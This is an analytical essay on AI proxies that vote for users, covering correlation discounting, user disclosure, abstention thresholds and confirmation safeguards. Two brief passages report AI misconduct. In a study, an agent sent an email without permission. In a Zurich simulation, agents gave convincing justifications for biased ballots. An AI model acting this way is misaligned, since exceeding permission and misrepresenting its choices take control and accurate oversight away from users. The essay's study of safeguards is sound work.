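Under quadratic funding, a project that receives $8 from one person gets no subsidy. If eight people give $1 each, the project is due $64, of which $56 is subsidy (before organizers scale it to fit the pool). The formula rewards broad support, so a group of friends or fake accounts can exploit it.

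Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, propose paying more for support from people who have little in common. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe a version that Gitcoin, a grants platform for open-source software and other public goods, has used. This version compares social groups two at a time, and a project's subsidy grows only if people from both groups support the project. A project with eight $1 donors gets no subsidy if they all belong to one group, but $8 before scaling if they are split evenly between two groups.

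Gitcoin's organizers chose the new formula, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of 38 funding rounds. All eight round managers whom Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed thought it distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. An earlier design failed because the groups overlapped so much that the formula discounted every donation, and all projects ended up with nearly equal funding.

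The main real-world evidence concerns donations. Miller, Weyl and Kanich sketch an extension to voting but don't test it. Plurality's *⿻ Voting* lists "correlation discounting" in elections among ideas for the future and notes that it would need identity systems that record people's social connections. Summer of Protocols' *Plurality in Practice* says that voting rules of this kind have had little experimental validation.

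For AI proxies, the natural groups would be the users of each base model. Suppose 80% of voters delegate to the model with the 3.28-point error towards B. A has 52% support but gets only 49.4% of the vote. If officials count each proxy's vote as half a vote, A still loses, with 49.8%. If they count it as a quarter, A wins with 50.4%. If everybody used the same model, the discount would apply to all votes equally and change nothing.

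Such a rule breaches equal suffrage. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) describe the case for one person, one vote, which is that it gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome, though they think the norm neglects how strongly people care. Under the discount, a citizen who delegates because she works two jobs would have a quarter of the influence of a neighbor who fills in the ballot himself.

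Discounting agreement can also produce the wrong winner when the proxies make no mistakes. Suppose A has 55% support among the 80% of voters who delegate and 40% among the rest, for a total of 52%. If each delegated vote counts as a quarter, the two groups carry equal weight and A loses with 47.5%. One of the Gitcoin managers raised the same objection, that people who independently reach the same conclusion "start getting penalized". Miller, Weyl and Erichsen accept that natural and planned coordination look the same mathematically. The discount therefore can't distinguish proxies that share an error from users who share an opinion, whereas an audit can do so by asking the users.

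### How much will users tell their proxies?

Better information about each user would prevent some errors from arising, but users have to supply it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* analyzes how much they would reveal. Two people have positions on a line, and each has a proxy that expresses

αθ + (1 − α)μ

where θ is the user's position, μ is the model's default and α is how much the user reveals, from 0 to 1. (This is the simple version that the study uses for its numerical examples.) The group's decision is the average of the two proxies' positions. Each person wants a decision close to their own position, but revealing more takes effort, and revealing everything would take infinite effort. Nobody does so, and the default fills the gap.

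Suppose the model's default is 0 and both people want 3. Under the study's cost formula, each reveals two-thirds and the decision is 2. Each relies partly on the other to do the explaining, so the decision moves towards a default that neither wants. If one person wants 3 and the other wants −3, each reveals eight-ninths because each has to counter the other. The decision is then 0, the same compromise they would have reached in person. The model's default therefore does the most damage when users want the same thing and the default is something else.

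The study covers only two people, but its reasoning suggests a worse result for an electorate. If revealing information took the same effort in a group of a thousand, one person's information would move the average so little that revealing any wouldn't be worthwhile, and everyone's proxy would follow the default.

Nobody has tested these predictions on people. People already ignore similar logic when they vote, and a proxy that can read years of their existing conversations requires no new effort from them. The study also finds that people reveal more when doing so is easier, for example by voice. Habermolt's single-topic interviews are one attempt to make it easier.

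### Returning questions to the user

A proxy could leave a question to its user when it has too little information to answer. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this with survey workers, letting a digital twin answer only when the model gave its answer a probability above 75%. The paper reports that the twins' answers were close to the workers' own, but the twins answered only 51.1% of the questions. At that rate, a voter with a hundred ballot items would still have to fill in about fifty.

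A service can choose the threshold by checking the proxy against people's real answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for doing this with factual questions. The method estimates the error rate among accepted answers at each threshold and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping that total below a chosen limit.

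The number of questions this leaves to the user depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. The figure was between 51% and 68% for confidence that models stated in words or numbers, and between 62% and 80% for the models' internal probabilities. These were factual questions too, and a proxy may be just as confident when it substitutes its default for a user's opinion.

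Limiting the proxies' error rate does not control which side their errors favor, and letting them abstain can create a bias where there was none. Suppose 52% of voters want A and the proxies never cast a wrong vote, but they abstain for 20% of A's supporters and 5% of B's. If the users whose proxies abstain don't vote themselves, A gets 47.7% of the votes cast and loses.

Another option is to return only close votes to the public. Officials would count the proxies' votes first and call an ordinary vote if the lead was smaller than the error that past audits had found. Judging by the 49 Swiss votes, a limit of three points would return about one in five. But a published first count could influence the second, and a shared error larger than the limit would go unnoticed. Neither this rule nor one that returns votes a user has marked as important seems to have been tested.

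### Confirming before the vote counts

The simplest safeguard is to show users the completed ballot and wait for their approval. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) offers some support for asking first. In its study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, the agent sent an email without permission. Watching the agent and reacting afterwards did not prevent this, and nearly all the students regretted delegating the task. The paper recommends showing people what an agent intends to do before it acts.

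For shareholder votes, Fulay and colleagues suggest sending notices of each decision and the reasons for it, so that investors can correct their representative. A notice sent after the vote can improve only later votes. The reasons may not help much, because the agents in the Zurich simulation gave convincing explanations for their biased ballots.

People may also approve whatever they see, as many funds seem to do with their pre-filled ballots. Training their own proxy might make this worse. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that helping to design an agent may lead people to trust it too much. None of these studies measured how many wrong votes a confirmation screen would catch in an election.

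The confirmation step could also supply audit samples. If each of a million users voted on two randomly chosen questions of a hundred-item ballot before seeing the proxy's choices, every question would get 20,000 independent answers. In the example with the 3.3-point error, that would reduce the standard error of the corrected result to about 0.2 points. Users would have only two questions to answer, but the method would work only if they answered them, and it too is untested.
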